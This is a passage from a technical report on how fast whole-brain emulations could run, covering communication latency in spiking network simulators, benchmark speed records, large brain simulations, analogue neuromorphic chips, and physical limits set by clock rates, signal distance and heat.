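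Simplifying the neurons does not remove this limit. On ten processes, Cremonesi and Schürmann's simplest model ran roughly 10,000 times faster than their most detailed one, but on large clusters the gap narrowed to about 100 times, because a message takes the same time whatever kind of neuron sent it. Their predictions assume 2019 hardware and leave out programs that let processors run ahead of one another. But *Scaling of a large-scale simulation of synchronous slow-wave and asynchronous awake-like activity* (2019) describes the same pattern in a working simulator, where communication comes to take longer than computation as the number of neurons per process falls.

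Lober and colleagues found a cost that the hop time leaves out. They timed a network of 128 brain areas, each with 130,000 neurons, on 128 nodes (a node is one computer in the cluster). The nodes spent most of the communication phase waiting for the slowest one to finish its work. An average cycle took a node 1.6 milliseconds of computing, but the longest took 18.35 milliseconds, and Lober and colleagues did not establish why such slow cycles occur. They model the effect by treating computing times as random, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ nodes all have to wait for the slowest, the expected time per cycle is

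$$
\mu + \xi_M\,\sigma
$$

where $\xi_M$ is the number of standard deviations by which the slowest of $M$ nodes typically exceeds the mean. For a normal distribution it is about 2.6 with 128 nodes and 4 with 20,000, so a larger machine waits longer.

The measured times imply a very low ceiling on speed. Each 0.1 milliseconds of model time took 2.27 milliseconds to simulate. Subtracting the computing time leaves about 0.67 milliseconds for waiting and exchange. If that time stayed the same, even unlimited processors could not run the network faster than 0.15× real time. The true ceiling is probably higher, because some of the waiting would shrink along with each node's share of the work. The exchange took more than a hundred times as long as the 1 to 5 microseconds in the tables above. Lober and colleagues therefore blame waiting, while Cremonesi and Schürmann blame latency, but exchanging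 spikes less often would reduce both.

### Longer delays and better placement

Processors simulating distant brain regions could exchange spikes less often, because spikes take longer to travel between those regions. Lober and colleagues cite measurements from the visual areas of macaque monkeys, where spikes travel at about 3.5 metres per second and need several milliseconds to cross from one area to another. Simulators usually can't exploit this. NEST assigns neurons to processors in turn, which, according to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, balances the load best if the network is uniform. But every processor then holds neurons from every area, so the whole machine has to exchange spikes as often as the shortest local connection requires. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) draws the same conclusion for brain-scale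 models in general, unless the placement of neurons follows the brain's structure.

Lober and colleagues tried such a placement by giving each area its own node. Connections within an area took at least 0.1 millisecond and connections between areas at least 1 millisecond, so the nodes had to exchange spikes only once every ten cycles. The total run time fell by 30%. Data exchange took 76% less time, since one large message takes less time to send than ten small ones, and waiting time fell by 48%. They had used a formula to predict a 68% fall in waiting time, expecting a node's slow and fast cycles to partly cancel out over ten cycles, but a node could stay slow for thousands of cycles at a stretch.

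The overall gain was modest because the nodes still had to do all their computing. Repeating the earlier subtraction with the new times raises the ceiling from 0.15× to 0.37×. The benchmark also slightly overstated the method's benefit, because all its areas were the same size. Some areas of a real brain are larger or more active than others, and the rest of the nodes would have to wait for a node that held one of those.

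A human brain area wouldn't fit on one node at any useful speed. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so if it has around a hundred areas, each contains some 160 million. In Binder's neuron model, one H100 would need about 425 microseconds to update that many, which is slower than real time. A fast emulation would have to spread each area over hundreds of chips, and those chips would still have to exchange spikes every 0.1 millisecond. The ceiling then has two parts:

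$$
\text{speedup} < \min\left(\frac{d_{\text{local}}}{T_{\text{local}}},\ \frac{d_{\text{far}}}{T_{\text{global}}}\right)
$$

Suppose a global exchange takes 5 microseconds and an exchange among the chips of one area takes 1 microsecond. If the neurons are spread evenly across the chips, the global exchange limits the emulation to 20×. If each area has its own group of chips, the global exchange allows 200× but the local one allows only 100×, so the ceiling is 100×. The longer delays between areas therefore help an emulation reach 100×, but going beyond that requires a faster local exchange.

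CerebroSim uses the delays differently, to send some spikes early while the processors compute. Spikes take 76 steps on average to cross a connection, though some take only one. The program first sends the spikes that are due immediately, then uses any spare time to send the others. With the whole brain, four times as many nodes made the simulation about 3.8 times faster. With half a brain, the last doubling, from 9,216 nodes to 18,432, made it only about 1.5 times faster, because the computing now finished before the communication did. A quarter-brain on 9,216 nodes had the same number of neurons per node as the half-brain on 18,432, but scaled much better. This suggests that communication takes longer on a larger machine even when each node has the same amount of work.

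A more radical approach lets processors run past the minimum delay and correct any mistakes afterwards. In *OACM* (Feng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the processors synchronise only once per window of several steps and save every neuron's recent states. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neuron to the moment the spike should have arrived and recalculates from there. If the recalculation shows that the neuron should not have fired, the program sends an "anti-spike" to cancel the mistaken one. On a model of the marmoset brain, with up to 174 nodes, this and two improvements to message handling made the simulation up to 1.4 times faster.

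It is unclear whether this method could let an emulation run faster than the ceiling. A neuron with 2,000 incoming synapses, each carrying one spike per second, receives a spike about every five steps. At 1,000×, a 1-microsecond message takes ten steps to arrive, so processors would be redoing their work for many neurons much of the time. Each correction that changed whether a neuron fired would also trigger more messages, which would arrive late too.

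### A network designed for 100×

Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2020) worked out in *Communication Architecture Enabling 100x Accelerated Simulation of Biological Neural Networks* what kind of network could run a billion neurons at 100×. They set aside half of each 1-microsecond step for computing. Their design has a million nodes, each simulating 1,000 neurons in a patch of cortex about 0.11 millimetres across. Neighbouring patches go on neighbouring nodes.

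This layout suits the grey matter, where spikes travel at no more than 2.2 millimetres per millisecond and so cross about two patches in one step. The white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, is harder to handle this way because its fastest fibres carry spikes at up to 60 millimetres per millisecond, or about 53 patches per step. If messages passed from neighbour to neighbour, each hop would have to take less than 20 nanoseconds to keep up, but Kauth and colleagues put the practical minimum at around 100 nanoseconds.

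They solved this by adding links to nodes 3, 11 and 31 places away, which cut the requirement from about 50 hops per step to two. They also removed the global exchange. Each node waits only for the nodes it is linked to, so synchronisation time does not increase with the size of the machine.

In a detailed simulation of this network, links with a latency of 100 nanoseconds allowed a 100× speedup when each of a node's 32 cables carried 92.5 gigabits per second. At 72 gigabits per second, the speedup fell to 81×. Cremonesi and Schürmann found that network bandwidth didn't matter on their much smaller clusters, but it matters here because a million nodes forwarding one another's spikes at 100× produce far more traffic.

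Kauth and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf hardware already meets these requirements, which seems generous. The board they tested had a latency of 140 nanoseconds at 6 gigabits per second on each cable, and 270 nanoseconds at 12.5. Other chips offered much more bandwidth, but the team did not measure one that also had the latency they needed. The study also leaves out memory access. Still, it shows that the 1-microsecond barrier is a limit of general-purpose networks. Two hops of 100 nanoseconds would allow a speed of up to 500× if computing took no time.

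### How much does local wiring help?

Commenters on an online forum disagreed about this. One expected speed to rise almost in proportion to the hardware, because signals in the brain travel at only tens of metres per second. One could therefore cut the brain into little cubes and run each on its own machine, connected to its six neighbours. A million machines might then run an emulation 500,000 times faster than one machine could. Another replied that neurons spend their time waiting for one another, so adding processors stops helping once every neuron has its own. A third expected communication between processors to limit the speed much sooner, and illustrated this with invented numbers in which the gains stop at about 3×.

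The third commenter's example assumes that every machine needs data from the whole brain at every step. Kauth and colleagues' design avoids that, and the commenter conceded that slow signals would make the problem less severe. Some of the problem would remain, because smaller cubes have more surface relative to their volume. Halving a cube's side leaves it with an eighth of the neurons but a quarter of the surface, so twice as much traffic crosses the boundary per neuron.

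The first commenter's figure is more reasonable than it sounds, because it is relative to a single machine. One H100 would take about 0.23 seconds to do the neuron arithmetic for one step of a human brain, if the brain fit in its memory. A million H100s, with two 100-nanosecond hops per step, would take about 0.43 microseconds, which is roughly 530,000 times faster than one H100 and 233× real time. If the exchange took 1 microsecond per step instead, they would reach only 81×. Near-linear growth ends soon after a million machines. Ten million with the faster links would reach about 450×, less than twice the speed for ten times the hardware. Linking each machine only to its six nearest neighbours would not be enough, because white matter connects distant parts of the brain.

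In another forum discussion, Jacob Cannell estimated a maximum speed of 100× to 1,000× real time with the best links between computers then available. He assumed that 5% of the connections in the cortex run between regions and that neurons fire about once a second, which gave about 1 gigabyte per second of traffic between regions at real-time speed. At 1,000×, the traffic would be a terabyte per second, which he thought a few hundred computers could handle.

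Cannell's traffic figure is probably too low. Kauth and colleagues assume that 40% of a neuron's targets are far away. Even at 5%, a neuron with 2,000 synapses has about a hundred distant ones, so nearly every spike might have to leave its region. Modern networks could carry the extra data, but Cannell's estimate leaves out latency. If signals between regions take 1 millisecond in the brain, a global exchange that takes 1 microsecond would be just fast enough for 1,000×. At that speed, the chips within each region would have 0.1 microseconds for each step, and a single hop over the fastest link that Kauth and colleagues considered practical would take all of it.

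## How fast have simulations of brain tissue actually run?

The fastest digital simulation of cortex at natural density runs at 22.7 times real time, but it covers a patch with less than a millionth of the human brain's neurons. Simulating one second of a network with as many neurons as a human brain took at least 65 seconds. Neither speed means much without the details of the model, because simpler neurons and sparser connections take less computation to simulate.

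### A common benchmark

Most speed records come from one model, which Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann introduced in 2014. It represents the tissue beneath one square millimetre of the surface of sensory cortex, with 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses, or 3,880 per neuron. Each of its four layers has excitatory neurons, which make their targets more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to fire. A steady current or a stream of random spikes replaces input from the rest of the brain.

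*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews the attempts to run this model faster. Earlier modellers often shrank their networks to fit the computer, and nobody could be sure how much that changed the activity. The 2014 model removed that doubt by including all the local neurons and synapses, but it is hard to run fast. Any neuron can connect to any other, so programmers can't reduce communication between processors by putting neighbouring neurons on the same one. The shortest delay between neurons is a single 0.1-millisecond time step, so processors have to exchange spikes at every step. At first, computers needed several minutes to simulate one second of activity.

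A run counts towards the record only if its activity matches reference data on how often the neurons fire, how irregular their spikes are and how strongly pairs of neurons correlate. The table combines results collected by Senk and colleagues with those collected by Schöfmann and colleagues.

| Year | Hardware | Speedup | Wall-clock time per 0.1 ms step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | One data-centre GPU | 0.54× | 184 µs |
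| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1× | 100 µs |
| 2021 | One GPU | 1.4× | 70 µs |
| 2022 | Two CPU servers | 1.9× | 53 µs |
| 2022 | IBM machine with 345 FPGA nodes | 4× | 25 µs |
| 2023 | One consumer GPU | 3.7× | 27 µs |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGA boards | 20× | 5 µs |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 22.7× | 4.4 µs |

SpiNNaker, the first machine to reach real time, links many small, low-power processors through a network designed for tiny messages. In 2018 it ran the benchmark 20 times slower than real time. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, traced part of the slowdown to bursts of activity. The simulated network produces about 25 spikes per step on average but sometimes around 90, and the original starting voltages set off more than 4,000 in the first step. Each processor core had been updating its own neurons and also handling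 every spike that reached them. Rhodes and colleagues divided these jobs among groups of cores and chose starting voltages that avoided the initial burst. The machine then finished every step on time for 12 hours in several separate runs.

Two ordinary servers with 128 cores each together reached 1.9× real time in 2022. Kurth and colleagues found that the speed depended heavily on cache, the small, fast memory close to the cores. In one test, they added cores one at a time, spacing them so that they shared as little cache as possible. The simulation abruptly slowed when they added the 33rd core, the first that had to share its largest cache with another.

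A single consumer GPU reached 3.7× the following year. IBM's machine, which uses FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture), is slightly faster, at 4×, in a table by Senk and colleagues, although they write that the GPU result took back the lead. More arithmetic capacity can't remove the overhead of launching routines on a GPU. The program behind the 3.7× result launches four routines in every step. If each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds, as on one machine that Senk and colleagues cite, launching alone limits the speed to about 10×.

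The jump to 20× came from neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 FPGA boards. Some of the designers of the 100× network described earlier built it, again adding long links so that spikes need fewer hops. Each simulation step takes 5 microseconds. According to Senk and colleagues, clusters of ordinary processors need longer than that for communication alone.

### The 2026 record

In October 2026, Schöfmann and colleagues ran the benchmark at 22.7× on four Graphcore IPUs, which are commercial AI chips. Each IPU has 1,472 cores, and each core has 624 kilobytes of its own on-chip memory. A core can read any address in that memory within six clock cycles, or about 3 nanoseconds. This suits a brain model because each spike requires reading synapses from scattered addresses. The four chips have 5,888 cores, so each core updates only 13 or 14 neurons and stores about 51,000 synapses.

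At 22.7×, a step lasts 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,000 clock cycles. If every core checked every spike in the network, it would waste much of that time on spikes that activate none of its synapses. Schöfmann and colleagues avoid this by arranging the cores in a grid of 16 rows and 368 columns. A row contains about 4,800 neurons and a column about 210. Each core stores the synapses from one row's neurons to one column's neurons.

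The simulation follows the usual cycle, but the grid determines where the spikes go. After the neurons update, each row lists the ID numbers of its firing neurons, usually only one or two, and sends the list to the core in each column that stores the synapses from that row. Each of these cores adds the weights of the firing neurons' synapses to its own copy of its column's input. Finally, the 16 cores in each column add up their copies to get every neuron's complete input.

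The number of rows is a compromise. With more rows, each core searches fewer spikes, but each spike activates more synapses on that core, so the work is spread less evenly. Every core runs six threads, or streams of instructions. With 16 rows, Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that a thread processes 2.7 active synapses per step on average, while the busiest processes about 18 and the others have to wait for it.

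Doubling the number of IPUs from four to eight slowed the simulation to at most 15.6×. A step took 6.4 microseconds, although each core had half as many neurons. Schöfmann and colleagues explain that the model needs so little computing that short communication paths matter more than extra cores. The ceiling formula in the previous section treated the time for an exchange as constant, so extra processors eventually stopped helping. Here, the larger machine apparently lost more time to communication than it saved on computing. Four chips are the fewest that can hold the model, so using more or fewer of the same chips can't raise this program's speed above 22.7×.

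The record does not include preparation time. Building the table that cores use to look up synapses takes about 130 seconds, and compiling the program takes another 4 seconds. Simulating 15 minutes of model time takes 40 seconds, so with a fresh build the effective speedup is only about 5×. The overhead hardly matters for a full day of model time, which takes 63 minutes to simulate, and researchers can save a build and reuse it.

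The new system is only about a tenth faster than neuroAIx, but it is easier to change. A new neuron model compiles for the IPU in seconds, while an FPGA often requires generating a new circuit design.

### Why neuroscientists want 100×

Schöfmann and colleagues describe 100× real time as the goal of the modelling community. The main reason is learning, which changes the brain over hours, days and weeks. A week of model time takes 7.4 hours at 22.7× and 1.7 hours at 100×. Senk and colleagues argue that running many simulations side by side would not help much, because researchers often need the result of one run before they can plan the next. They add that machines that interact with the physical world gain nothing from running faster than real time.

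However, none of the runs in the table includes learning. The benchmark's synapses have fixed strengths, and Senk and colleagues expect longer run times when those strengths can change.

### Larger networks

Simulations of larger networks have run much more slowly. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* describes a model of 32 visual areas in the macaque cortex, with 4.13 million neurons. The model took about 15 seconds to simulate one second on 32 GPUs, one for each area. Each GPU handled about 2.5 times as many synapses as the benchmark has. In 2018, a single GPU of the same type ran the benchmark at 0.54× real time, eight times faster than the macaque model. The two simulations used different programs, but communication between machines probably accounts for much of the gap. According to the paper, it is the main bottleneck in large networks of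 simple neurons.

Simulating 10 seconds of activity in a model of one human hemisphere, with millions of neurons, took about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine, according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026). If all the cores worked throughout, the run took about 16 minutes, roughly 94 times slower than real time.

Lu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons on 14,012 GPUs. This appears to be the network that Schons put at 1/120 of real-time speed. That speed applies only when the neurons fire about 30 times per second, far more often than most neurons in the cortex do:

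| Average firing rate | Wall-clock time per simulated second | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 spikes per second | 65 seconds | 0.015× |
| About 15 spikes per second | 78.8 seconds | 0.013× |
| About 30 spikes per second | 118.8 seconds | 0.008× |

Raising the firing rate fourfold less than doubled the run time, so most of the machine's work at the lowest rate seems to happen whether or not neurons fire.

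Lu and colleagues simplified the network in several ways to make it fit. Neurons in the cerebellum, which make up 69 of the 86 billion, receive 100 connections each on average, and the others receive 1,000. (These averages imply about 24 trillion connections, half of the 47.8 trillion synapses that Lu and colleagues report, perhaps because each connection acts through two kinds of receptor.) Spikes arrive without travel delay. The program also appears to advance in steps of 1 millisecond, ten times as long as the benchmark's. With the usual 0.1-millisecond steps, it would update every neuron ten times as often and probably run much more slowly.

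CerebroSim, the September 2026 simulation on the LineShine supercomputer, has the same number of neurons but about 100 trillion synapses, and includes travel delays. Feng and colleagues report that the computation took about 2,900 seconds on 18,432 nodes. They do not say how much model time the run covered, so its speed is unknown. According to Futurism's *Computer Brain*, a team led by Diesmann at the Jülich research centre in Germany plans to simulate a network the size of the human brain on JUPITER, a European supercomputer.

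The most detailed large simulation is of the whole mouse cortex, presented by a Japanese and American team in November 2025. It has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and it divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments. The news site GeekWire reports that Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, needed at most 32 seconds to simulate one second. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, told the site that even much smaller models with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

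| Network | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Neuron model | Hardware | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark patch of cortex | 77,169 | 3,880 | Integrate-and-fire | 4 IPUs | 22.7× |
| Macaque visual cortex | 4.13 million | 5,900 | Integrate-and-fire | 32 GPUs | 0.07× |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 2,900 | Hundreds of compartments | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | 0.03× |
| Lu and colleagues' human-sized network | 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 connections | Integrate-and-fire | 14,012 GPUs | 0.008× to 0.015× |
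| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 1,200 | Integrate-and-fire | 18,432 nodes | Not reported |

The mouse cortex simulation and Lu and colleagues' network ran at speeds within a factor of four of each other, but each Fugaku node in the mouse simulation handled about 62 neurons, while each of Lu and colleagues' GPUs handled about 6 million. The mouse simulation is therefore the better guide to how much computing biological detail requires. It is also far more detailed than the five-compartment model in the hardware budget above, which may need far less computing per neuron.

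Fruit fly models are small enough to avoid most of these problems. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* describes a model of the fly's whole brain with about 100,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and 50 million synapses. It has slightly more neurons than the benchmark but only a sixth as many synapses. A single consumer GPU runs the benchmark at 3.7 times real-time speed, so current hardware should run this fly model in real time or faster, although this is inferred from the model's size, not measured.

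### Analogue chips

Analogue chips, in which each neuron is a physical circuit, can run much faster. BrainScaleS-2, the chip on which Schreiber and colleagues simulated their bees, is built to run about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons. All the neurons on the chip work at once, so a network that fills the chip runs as fast as one that uses a small part of it.

The drawback is that each synapse needs its own circuit. A digital processor can work through thousands of synapses one after another and keep their weights in ordinary memory, but a BrainScaleS-2 chip has only 512 neuron circuits with 256 synapses each, or 131,072 synapses in total. Engineers can join circuits to give one neuron more inputs, but a benchmark neuron, with 3,880 synapses, would take up 16 circuits, so a chip would hold only 32 such neurons. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the whole benchmark would need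 more than 2,000 chips. At the same density, the 170 trillion synapses of a human brain would need about 1.3 billion chips, which would have to exchange spikes a thousand times faster than the brain does.

An older system, BrainScaleS-1, puts its circuits on a whole silicon wafer and runs 10,000 times faster than biology, so it simulates a second of model time in 0.1 milliseconds. The wafer has 196,000 neuron circuits but only 43 million synapses, a seventh of what the benchmark needs. Researchers have therefore run only a scaled-down version of the benchmark on it, with a different synapse model to match the circuits. Senk and colleagues leave this result out of their speed comparison because it does not use the full network.

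### What the models leave out

None of these simulations reproduces a particular brain. The benchmark draws its connections at random, using probabilities measured in rats and cats. The program would still pass the benchmark's accuracy test if it mixed up individual synapses. Senk and colleagues cite a study in which the correlations between neurons stayed the same after the researchers gave all synapses of each type the same average weight. Such a test is fine for studying cortex in general, but an emulation would need a much stricter one, because a person's memories presumably depend on which synapses are strong and which are weak.

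Lu and colleagues came closer to modelling an individual, since they used brain scans of a member of their own team. They divided the brain into about 24,000 small regions and set the number of neurons in each by its volume of grey matter. A second type of scan, which traces nerve fibres but not the direction in which they carry signals, gave the probability of a connection between any two regions. The individual connections were still random. The team then adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the model reproduced the changes in blood oxygen recorded by the scanner.

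The simulated and recorded signals had an average correlation of 0.93 when the volunteer was at rest, but an average of only 0.53 across the brain when the volunteer looked at pictures and rated them. Even the higher correlation is weak evidence that the model resembles this person's brain neuron by neuron, because Lu and colleagues fitted a network of 200 million neurons with 100 connections each and found that larger networks with the same statistics produced very similar signals.

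Random connections also save memory in a way that an emulation could not copy. Instead of storing a neuron's synapses, CerebroSim can regenerate them from a random seed each time the neuron fires. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. IBM's 4× run of the benchmark relied on the same method. It works because the synapses are random and never change. A person's synapses can't be regenerated from a seed, so an emulation would have to store them all and read them from memory.

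The fly model uses a map of real wiring, but a wiring map doesn't show how each neuron responds to its input, and it gives only indirect evidence of how strong each synapse is.

Most of the simulations also leave out long-term learning. Synapses do not learn in the benchmark runs, in CerebroSim, or in the models of Lu and colleagues and the mouse cortex team, although BrainScaleS-1 has synapse circuits that can change strength. Feng and colleagues say the biological evidence is too limited to set the learning rules for a whole brain. The mouse model also lacks neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond to their input, and its sensory input is not very detailed. Arkhipov told GeekWire that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make the model complete or accurate, and that realistic simulations will need much more experimental data.

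## How much faster than a brain could purpose-built hardware run?

Well-known estimates of how fast a digital mind could run range from 10,000× to over 1,000,000×, far above the 22.7× record for simulated cortex. These estimates come from comparing the parts of a computer with the parts of a brain, and nobody has measured such speeds in anything resembling a mind.

### Switches and signals

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare switching rates. Transistors switch billions of times per second, while even unusually fast neurons fire only about a hundred times. Suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike. At a billion operations per second, the speedup is

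$$
\frac{10^{9}\ \text{per second}}{1{,}000 \times 100\ \text{per second}} = 10{,}000
$$

The book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, explains that the 1,000 operations happen in series, each depending on the one before, while any number of transistors may work in parallel at each stage. The figure covers the signal that a spike carries and is not a prediction about simulating neurons in biological detail. It leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, though the supplement says it would be surprising if that took well over a thousand further operations in series.

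Hanson gets larger numbers in *Scales*, a chapter of his book *The Age of Em*. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, and circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. That is about 1 million times faster than the fastest fibres and 300 million times faster than the slowest. If signal delays limit the speed, these figures are the maximum speedup for hardware the size of a brain, and smaller hardware could go faster. The lower figure matters most, because an emulation has to deliver every signal on time, including those the brain sends along its fastest fibres.

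Hanson also notes that a neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest known circuits can switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program could compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 of those cycles, it would take 15 nanoseconds, making it about a million times faster than the neuron. Hanson's estimate assumes that energy and cooling are cheap enough to justify using such circuits. Commercial processors have much slower clocks. An H100 runs at about 1.8 gigahertz, so 10,000 cycles take 5.7 microseconds, which reduces the speedup to about 3,500×.

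### How many cycles an emulation gets

A neuron that fires 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds between spikes, or 100 time steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Yudkowsky and Soares allow 1,000 operations per spike, which comes to ten clock cycles per step, and the machine would have to fit its whole simulation cycle into those ten cycles. The Graphcore chips that hold the cortical record take about 8,000 cycles per step to simulate neurons much simpler than the five-compartment kind.

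If each step takes $n$ cycles and the clock runs at $f$ cycles per second, then

$$
\text{speedup} = \frac{f \times 100\ \text{microseconds}}{n}
$$

At 1 gigahertz, a machine that takes 1,000 cycles per step would run at 100× the speed of a brain, and one that takes 100 cycles would run at 1,000×. Even at one cycle per step, a 1-gigahertz machine would reach only 100,000×, so a million-fold speedup would also require a 10-gigahertz clock.

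A model with longer time steps would loosen this limit, if the emulation still behaved like the original brain. Analogue circuits avoid the limit because they have no time steps. Spikey's neurons already run at 10,000×, so individual artificial neurons can be that fast. The difficulty is getting 86 billion of them to work together at that speed.

### A clock rate is not a thinking rate

Ege Erdil argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that nothing useful happens in a GPU within one clock cycle. On Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, reading from the nearest cache takes about 30 cycles, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. The smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or 6,300 cycles. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds, as long as one time step of an emulation running in real time.

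Large language models of the A100 era did about 200 such multiplications, one after another, to produce one token, a word or part of a word. That took about 20 milliseconds, so a user got at most 50 tokens per second, not far from human reading speed. A GPU can serve many users in the same 20 milliseconds, but it can't start a user's next token until it has finished the previous one.

Most of these delays come from the GPU's design, and the Graphcore chips, with their six-cycle memory reads, avoid some of them. Erdil's objection is therefore a good argument against inferring a speedup from an existing GPU's clock speed, but a weaker argument for a limit on hardware designed to emulate brains.

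The passage in Yudkowsky and Soares' book set off a similar dispute on an online forum in 2025. One critic pointed out that a neuron has about a thousand synapses, each needing at least one floating-point operation per spike, and that each of those operations takes many transistor operations. The total number of transistor operations per spike could therefore be far above 1,000, perhaps in the billions. A defender replied that only operations done in series affect speed, and that the critic was counting all of them. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has roughly 5,000 logic gates of four transistors each, or about 20,000 transistors, but a multiplication takes only about eight clock cycles because much of the work is done in parallel. The parallel work adds to the machine's size and electricity use.

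The defender was right about what the book meant, but the passage also leaves out the time it takes to move data, which can greatly reduce the speedup. In the same discussion, a critic imagined 7,000 fully interconnected neurons and estimated that an H100 would need a million cycles to update them once. Someone else noticed that this calculation multiplied two whole matrices together, when the update needs only one matrix and a list of 7,000 numbers, which takes a 7,000th of the arithmetic. But the chip still has to fetch 49 million connection weights, which takes about 33 microseconds at two bytes per weight and 3 terabytes per second. A fast neuron spikes every 10 milliseconds, so the speedup is about 300×, a thirtieth of the book's figure, even though the arithmetic takes almost no time.

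In a reply to Erdil's essay, an engineer who works on AI chips suggested that a purpose-built machine could keep every weight next to its own arithmetic circuit. An H100 has about 564,000 circuits that multiply and add, so giving each of a language model's 175 billion weights its own circuit would take the silicon of 310,000 H100s. The engineer put the brain's "clock" at 1 to 2 kilohertz and concluded that the machine would run about a million times faster than a brain. The same design would need the silicon of 300 million H100s for the 170 trillion synapses of a human brain.

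The engineer treated a person's reaction to an event as a chain of 187 layers of neurons. If each layer took ten cycles, a million-fold speedup would need a clock speed of 6.25 gigahertz. At the H100's clock speed, the speedup would be about 280,000×. Ten cycles per layer leaves less than one cycle for each simulated 0.1-millisecond step, so this would be a very fast artificial network rather than an emulation of the kind described so far.

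Erdil objected that such a machine, with a quadrillion multipliers, would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes more than 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock for the whole machine could tick only about 300,000 times per second. The engineer answered that nobody would use a single clock, since modern systems divide the work among many chips with their own clocks. That avoids the limit on clock rate, but as Erdil replied, signals would still take just as long to cross the machine.

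### How size limits speed

At 10 metres per second, a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel 0.1 metres through the brain. *Whole-Brain Propagation Delays in Multiple Sclerosis, a Combined Tractography-Magnetoencephalography Study* estimated speeds of about 3 to 60 metres per second in healthy people, with signals travelling faster along longer routes. This made delays between regions fairly uniform, so it is reasonable to use one delay figure for the whole brain.

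An emulation at speedup $s$ has to carry the same signal in 10 milliseconds divided by $s$. If the machine is $L$ metres across and its signals travel at half the speed of light, then

$$
s < \frac{0.01\ \text{s} \times 1.5\times10^{8}\ \text{m/s}}{L} = \frac{1.5\times10^{6}\ \text{m}}{L}
$$

| Width of machine | Time for a signal to cross | Greatest speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.67 nanoseconds | 15 million× |
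| 1 m | 6.7 nanoseconds | 1.5 million× |
| 100 m | 0.67 microseconds | 15,000× |

If some signals cross the brain at 60 metres per second, they take 1.7 milliseconds and every speedup in the table falls sixfold.

Local connections impose a limit of their own. During 0.1 milliseconds of model time, a signal in a machine running at its greatest speed covers one hundredth of the machine's width. Neurons with the shortest delays would have to sit within that distance of one another: 1 metre in the largest machine and 1 millimetre in the smallest. A machine laid out like a brain could manage this, because neurons with very short delays between them are close together in the brain too. (Modellers often use longer local delays. *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation*, which models the marmoset cortex, gives every local connection 2 milliseconds.)

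The table counts only the time signals spend travelling, and the electronics at each junction add more delay. Kauth and colleagues considered 100 nanoseconds a practical minimum for one hop, which is as long as a signal takes to travel 15 metres. At that minimum, even a machine of negligible size could not exceed 100,000× with a single hop between distant regions.

### Why it is hard to make the machine small

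The central estimate in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is 2 petabytes of state on 20,000 H100s. A hall full of those machines might be 100 metres across, and that distance would limit the emulation to at most 15,000× the speed of a brain. Silicon takes up very little of that space. At roughly 1,000 square millimetres per processor, the 20,000 chips have a total area of 20 square metres. Arranged in sheets stacked a millimetre apart, they would fill a cube 27 centimetres on a side, not counting the memory chips that sit next to them. The limit set by distance would then be more than 5 million×.

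But the cube would give off 14 megawatts of heat, since each H100 draws up to 700 watts. To remove that heat with water that warms by 30 degrees, pumps would have to push about 110 litres per second through a 20-litre block. Data centres are large mainly because chips need power, cooling and cables.

Memory also limits the speed. The H100 stores most of its data in dense memory that it reads too slowly for high speedups. The Graphcore chips have fast enough memory, but only about 0.9 gigabytes each, so storing 2 petabytes would take 2.2 million of them. If each takes up as much area as an H100's processor, laying them flat would cover a square 47 metres on a side, which limits the speed to 32,000×.

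Chipmakers already stack memory in layers because it gives off little heat, but they keep fast logic flat so that a cooler can touch all of it. A high-speed emulation needs logic and memory mixed closely together, and its memory would no longer run cool, because the machine would read every synapse thousands of times more often than a real-time emulation would.

If halving the length of every wire in a flat machine doubles its speed, the machine does twice as much work per second on a quarter of the area. Its heat per unit of area rises eightfold if each operation uses the same energy as before. Li and Vitányi's *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* gives the general rule that speeding up a flat device by shortening its connections multiplies the heat per unit of area by the cube of the speedup, so a tenfold speedup would produce a thousand times as much heat per unit of area.

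Shorter wires save some energy, because conventional wires use power in proportion to their length. One participant in a forum debate about brain efficiency argued that this saving, along with the shorter path for heat to escape, might mean that shrinking the hardware doesn't make it harder to cool. Jacob Cannell answered that the energy used for computation at the synapses doesn't fall when the wires get shorter, and would soon account for most of the heat. Cannell's point seems right for a machine that does a lot of arithmetic at each synapse.

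### How power rises with speed

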